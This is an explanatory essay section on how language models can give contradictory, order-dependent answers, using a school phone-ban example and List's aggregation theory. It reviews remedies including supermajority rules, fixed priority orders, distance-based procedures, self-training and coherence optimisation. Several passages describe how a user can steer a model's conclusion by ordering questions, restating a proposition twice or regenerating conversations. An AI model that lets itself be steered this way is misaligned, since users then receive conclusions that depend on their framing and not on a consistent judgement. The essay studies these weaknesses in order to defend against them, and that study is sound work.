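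Under List's impossibility result, a group that wants the order of the questions not to matter must give up at least one of three things: reaching a verdict on every question, treating its members equally, or coping with every combination of opinions. List considers giving up each in turn as a possible remedy.

### Requiring more than a majority

A group can leave a question open unless every member agrees on the answer. Its answers then never conflict and the order of the questions never matters, but a single dissenter can block an answer. The three blocs in the phone example agree only on the rule that links P, Q and R. A model that required unanimity would therefore give no answer on whether phones harm learning (P), whether the school may restrict what harms learning (Q) or whether it should ban phones (R).

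Requiring a supermajority is less restrictive. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) restate a result by Dietrich and List: a group avoids every contradiction if it accepts only propositions that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, where k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. With the connecting rule fixed, k is 3 for the phone agenda, so the threshold is two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then oppose any accepted proposition. The opponents of three accepted propositions can't make up the whole group, so at least one person accepts all three propositions, and the three must be compatible.

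Exactly two thirds of the public supports each of P, Q and not-R, so none passes. The threshold also rises with the number of premises. If a conclusion depends on ten premises, k is 11 and each proposition needs almost 91% support.

List shows that a supermajority rule can still leave weak path dependence. Suppose 70% of the public accepts P, 70% accepts Q, and 40% accepts both and therefore supports the ban. P and Q each pass the two-thirds threshold, but 40% support for the ban and 60% opposition both fall short. A user who asks about P and Q first can commit the model to supporting the ban, when it would otherwise take no side.

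Applying any threshold requires knowing how large each majority is. A model's confidence is a poor guide to this, so having the model estimate the percentage directly might work better.

### Following one person, or people who line up

A group can also stop treating everyone equally and adopt one member's views. A model that always answered as the first bloc would give two thirds of the public no influence on its answers. Picking a bloc at random for each conversation would be fairer, but a user who wanted support for the ban could keep starting new conversations until the first bloc came up, which would take three attempts on average.

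The remaining option is to limit the combinations of opinion. If people's opinions meet the condition of unidimensional alignment, majority voting gives the same result in every order. List proves that majority voting is then the only method that treats everyone equally and settles every question except ties. Opinions might meet this condition if people agree on the dimension that divides them, such as a scale from most liberal to most conservative, even if they never agree on the answers. A group could also impose the condition by forbidding some views.

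A developer can't make the public line up, but could leave one bloc's writing out of the training text. Without the third bloc, everyone left accepts P and opinion on Q and R is tied, which removes the contradiction but ignores a third of the public.

### Settling some questions first

The decision path can be an order in time, but List also reads it as an order of priority, in which some propositions carry more weight than others. A model could follow such an order whatever the user asks first, which would make premise-based questioning a fixed policy instead of the user's choice. If it always settled P and Q before R, a user who asked about the ban first would get the same "yes" as one who asked about it last.

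A fixed order protects a model better than it protects a committee, whose members can still vote insincerely on early questions.

Justifying the order is the hard part, as List points out. Putting facts before policies is easy to defend, since it would stop a government from deciding to act against a country and then inferring that the country must have weapons. But P is the only purely factual question on the phone agenda. A model that settled P first would always accept that phones harm learning, but a user could still get support for the ban by asking about Q next, or opposition by asking about R next.

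Putting all premises before conclusions closes that gap, but it can override a view that everyone shares. Endriss and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to phones. Suppose a third of the public thinks the only harm phones do is to distract pupils, another third thinks they only encourage bullying, and the last third thinks they only disturb sleep. Two thirds of the public rejects each claim, so starting from the premises leads the model to the conclusion that phones do none of these harms, even though everyone believes they do one of them.

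### Choosing the nearest consistent answers

Another approach is to look for the consistent set of answers that differs least from what people think. The *distance* between two sets of answers, H(J, J′), is the number of questions on which they differ. If Jᵢ is person i's set of answers, the *distance-based procedure* selects the complete and consistent set J with the smallest total

H(J, J₁) + H(J, J₂) + … + H(J, Jₙ).

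This is the median rule under another name. When the majority answers are consistent, the procedure selects them. In the phone example they aren't, and these are the alternatives, with each bloc counted as one person:

| Answers on P, Q and R | Distance from first bloc | Distance from second bloc | Distance from third bloc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
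| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority answers have a total of only 3, but the procedure excludes them because they contradict one another. The three blocs' views tie for first place, so something else has to decide whether the model supports the ban.

Small differences in weight would break the tie. If the blocs carry 40%, 35% and 25% of the weight, their views have average distances of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The model then adopts the first bloc's view and supports the ban, although 60% of the weighted opinion is against it.

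A user could also break the tie by putting the ban on the agenda twice in different words, so that every disagreement about it counts double. The totals in the table then become 6, 5, 5 and 6, which rules out support for the ban. Endriss and colleagues use the same effect in their proofs by adding many restatements of a formula to give it more weight. To prevent this, a model would have to recognise restatements and count them as one item.

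The procedure can also be slow. Endriss and colleagues show how to find the smallest total by repeatedly checking whether any consistent set has a total of at most K, halving the range of possible values of K each time. Each check is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly but may take very long to find. They prove that, in the worst case, finding the nearest consistent set is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and computer scientists believe it is harder. This hardly matters for three questions, which have eight possible combinations of answers, but fifty questions have more than a thousand trillion. Endriss and colleagues suggest that shortcuts from a related voting rule may still make the procedure practical.

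### Checking whether the questions can conflict

A developer might prefer to find out in advance which questions are risky. Endriss and colleagues call an agenda *safe* for an aggregation method if no combination of consistent individual opinions can make the method produce a contradiction. For majority voting, an agenda is safe exactly when it contains no inconsistent set of three or more propositions that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed.

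That guarantee depends on the model following the majority exactly, and real models follow it only roughly. Endriss and colleagues therefore also ask which agendas are safe for a whole class of methods. Suppose there are three people, and a method accepts any proposition that an odd number of them accept. "The school should ban phones and tablets" and "The school should not ban phones" can't both be true, but if exactly one person accepts each, the method accepts both. Majority voting could never accept both if these were the only two propositions. The odd-number method still treats all people and all propositions alike and follows unanimous views.

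If a method may also judge two wordings of the same proposition differently, as language models sometimes do, the guarantee holds only for agendas whose questions are essentially unrelated. Such agendas are of little use for discussing reasons and conclusions.

Checking whether an agenda is safe is also hard. A program can show that an agenda is unsafe by finding one minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, but it must rule out every such set to show that the agenda is safe. Endriss and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for a class one level above NP in the standard ranking of difficulty, even for plain majority voting.

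A program could still check the few propositions in one conversation, but it would have to translate ordinary sentences into logic. It would also raise many false alarms, because any argument with two independent premises and a conclusion that needs both is unsafe, even if the majority's actual answers are consistent.

### Training a model on its own arguments

So far, the remedies have changed how opinions combine. Betz and Richardson instead tried to repair models that had already learned conflicting answers. They gave each of their 120 small models four separate runs of further training, each with 600 steps. A step worked as follows:

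1. They drew 200 prompts from comparisons that the model strongly believed.
2. The model wrote five texts in response to each prompt.
3. They kept only texts that scored in the top 15% and had at least six well-formed sentences.
4. They hid the relation word in each of those sentences and trained the model to restore it.

The share of violated constraints fell from about 15% to less than 4% in one group of societies, whose 15 authors largely disagreed and could write down only some of their beliefs. As a baseline, Betz and Richardson gave models the same kind of further training on the authors' original texts. This produced no comparable gain, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

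Betz and Richardson think it comes from drawing inferences. A model trained on their short arguments could start from "1 is taller than 2" and "2 is taller than 3" and write "1 is taller than 3", even if it had given that sentence a low probability. Training on the sentence then raised its probability. When the researchers examined the texts, sentences that followed logically from earlier ones far outnumbered sentences that contradicted them, and the models sometimes wrote sentences they had given a low probability.

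In the models that started out overconfident, beliefs became less extreme at first but grew firmer again as training continued. So the models didn't become consistent simply by becoming unsure of everything.

Still, 4% is a lot for a user looking for a weak point. With 200 players, about 2.6 million sets of three comparisons form a cycle, and 4% of them is about 105,000. Not all of these would produce contradictory yes-or-no answers, but the user needs only one that does and that bears on the conclusion they want.

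It is also hard to predict which answers the training would preserve. A text that began with P and Q would argue for the phone ban, while one that began with P and not-R would argue that the school may not act. Because the prompts come from strong beliefs, the training would probably change the model's least certain answer, whether or not it was the wrong one.

*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) continued this work in the same artificial language. Further training on a model's own texts gradually brought its degrees of belief closer to the laws of probability as well as logic. It also helped models adjust their other beliefs after learning something new.

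Neither study shows that the method works on natural language. Betz and Richardson mention other ways to make ordinary language models more consistent. Kassner and others, for example, proposed attaching a separate component so that the whole system gives consistent answers. That component adds consistency from outside the model, whereas self-training is meant to develop it from the model's own ability to argue.

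### Coherence as a training goal

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why language models can improve without anyone telling them the right answers. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers a₁, …, aₙ as

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ given a₁) + … + log₂ p(aₙ given a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

The coherence of a set of answers is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. To find a set with high coherence, a program can pick a question at random, have the model answer it again given all its other answers, and repeat. Qiu and colleagues show that debate between two copies of a model is an instance of this process. They also relate it to *internal coherence maximisation*, a method by Wen and others that looks for answers that are each predictable from the rest. According to Qiu and colleagues, that method has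 matched training on correct answers without using any.

The most coherent answers need not be the most popular. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, with mustard or another sauce on burgers and ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise, at 30%, is therefore less popular than mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, which are each at 35%. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers because it is the most common combination, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others.

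In the phone example, a model that had learned exactly how the public's opinions go together would give each bloc's view a probability of one third and the contradictory combination of majority answers a probability of zero. Maximising coherence would remove the contradiction but leave the same three-way tie as the distance-based procedure.

Williams and colleagues' results suggest that real models may not have learned these connections well. The definition of coherence also assumes that the total doesn't depend on the order of the questions, but Kang measured order effects that violate this assumption. Qiu and colleagues accept that the assumption holds only approximately. They argue that their search method still works, but leave open how large the error can be.

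### Changing how the model takes questions

The simplest protection is to answer every question as if it began a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Armstrong's experiment did something similar, removing most carry-over by holding a model's internal state fixed. But the model would still contradict itself, and a user could hide the contradiction by leaving a question out, or could put both premises into one leading question. The model also couldn't follow an argument from one message to the next, which is much of the point of a conversation.

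A program could also ask the questions in every order and average the results. If the majority-mirroring model stands by its earlier answers, two of the six orders of P, Q and R lead to each of the three blocs' views. The model therefore accepts P in four orders, Q in four and R in two. Taking the most frequent answer to each question gives yes, yes and no, which is the original contradiction. Taking the most frequent complete set of answers gives a three-way tie.

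Averaging over question orders reveals the conflict but can't resolve it. An answer that stays the same in every order can't be steered by reordering the questions, and one that changes should carry a warning. With three questions, running all six orders takes 18 answers instead of three. For a longer list, a program would have to sample the orders.

A user or developer can also put the premises and the conclusion in a single question and ask for consistent answers. The model can then take the ban into account before answering P and Q. But it still writes its answers one after another, so the order of the propositions in the question may matter. Asking it to choose among the four consistent combinations avoids this, although the order of the options may affect the choice. Both methods cover only the propositions that the questioner thought to include.

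Finally, the model could report the conflict. When asked about the ban, it might reply that it would normally accept that phones harm learning and that the school may restrict things that harm learning, but that it would also normally oppose a ban. It could then say that these three answers can't all be right. A program could help by asking about each proposition in a fresh conversation and comparing the answers before the model replies.

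Reporting conflicts resembles giving up on settling every question, and it has a similar drawback, since someone who needs a decision doesn't get one. It could also make the model hesitate too often. Q, not-R and the connecting rule together imply that phones don't harm learning. A user could raise them to make the model report a conflict about P, although none of them is evidence about the effects of phones. The model therefore also needs a principle for deciding which conflicts count, such as not treating opinions about policy as reasons to doubt facts.

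### A consistent answer can be wrong

At most one of the three blocs is right about everything, so a remedy that makes the model adopt a bloc's view may make it consistently wrong. A model makes fewer claims under a supermajority threshold, but a claim with 95% support can still be false. The distance-based procedure stays close to public opinion even when the public is mistaken. Self-training can spread a mistake, because a model that starts from a false belief will write out the belief's consequences and learn those too. Betz and Richardson couldn't test for this, since their artificial world contained no fact about which player was taller.

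If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be false, whereas consistent answers could all be true. A consistent mistake is also easier to find than one that appears only when the questions come in a certain order, because every user who asks gets the same wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues make a stronger connection between coherence and accuracy, but it requires some known answers. Suppose someone checks N randomly chosen answers against the truth. With probability 1 − δ, the share of correct answers among those checked differs from the share among all the answers by at most

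√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

A coherence of −20 means that the model gives the whole set of answers a probability of about one in a million. If N is 1,000 and δ is 5%, the gap for such a set is at most 15 percentage points. For a less coherent set, at −100, the limit is 32 points. Coherence therefore makes a check more informative but can't replace it. It is also unclear what the check would be for Q, since people may disagree about a school's rights even when they agree on all the facts.

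### The developer as agenda setter

A fixed rule shifts power from the user to whoever writes the rule. With a fixed order of priority, the developer decides whether P and Q come before R, and so whether the model supports the ban. The developer must also choose the threshold for a supermajority rule, how to break ties in the distance-based procedure, and how to select texts for self-training. Shepsle's proposal to vote on one dimension at a time had the same problem, because the choice of dimensions affected the result. The developer's choice may also influence millions of conversations, while a user steers only one.

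A developer has to choose a general rule before knowing what people will ask, so it is harder to aim a rule like "facts before policies" at one particular conclusion than to pick an order of questions for a single conversation. This isn't a complete defence, because a developer who cared about phone bans could work out that putting premises first leads the model to endorse one.

Publishing the rule would help more. Outsiders could then ask about each proposition in a fresh conversation, work out what the rule implies and check that the model follows it. They could also see which conclusions depend on the rule and ask the developer to defend them. List likewise argues that a group doesn't need to defend its choice of order if every order leads to the same result, but that if the results differ, it matters a great deal whether the choice was justified.

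Reporting a conflict gives the developer less power than the other remedies do, because it shows the user the choice and lets them make it. The developer still decides when the model should report a conflict, but no available remedy removes the developer's influence, since the developer already selects the training text and the people who rate the model's answers.

### Good reasons to change the order

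A user who changes the order of questions may be thinking well. It makes sense to ask whether phones harm learning before asking whether to ban them. A user may also return to a question after noticing a premise they had overlooked. List cites work on rhetoric by Aragones and others, which suggests that people can change someone's beliefs just by organising what that person already knows, as both advertisers and good teachers do.

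Betz and Richardson based their self-training on *reflective equilibrium*, an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. It holds that people should adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together, and that neither always takes priority. Someone who opposes a phone ban and then considers P and Q may reason well either by changing their mind about the ban or by giving up Q because they find the ban so objectionable.

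A model that never changed its answer in response to earlier questions couldn't be steered by their order, but it also couldn't reason from its earlier answers. Changing its answer is a problem when the model could just as easily have reached the opposite conclusion and the user can't tell. A model could address this by also giving the answer it overruled. If it tells a parent that it supports the ban because of P and Q, but would have opposed the ban if asked about it first, the parent can decide whether to accept the ban or reject one of the premises.
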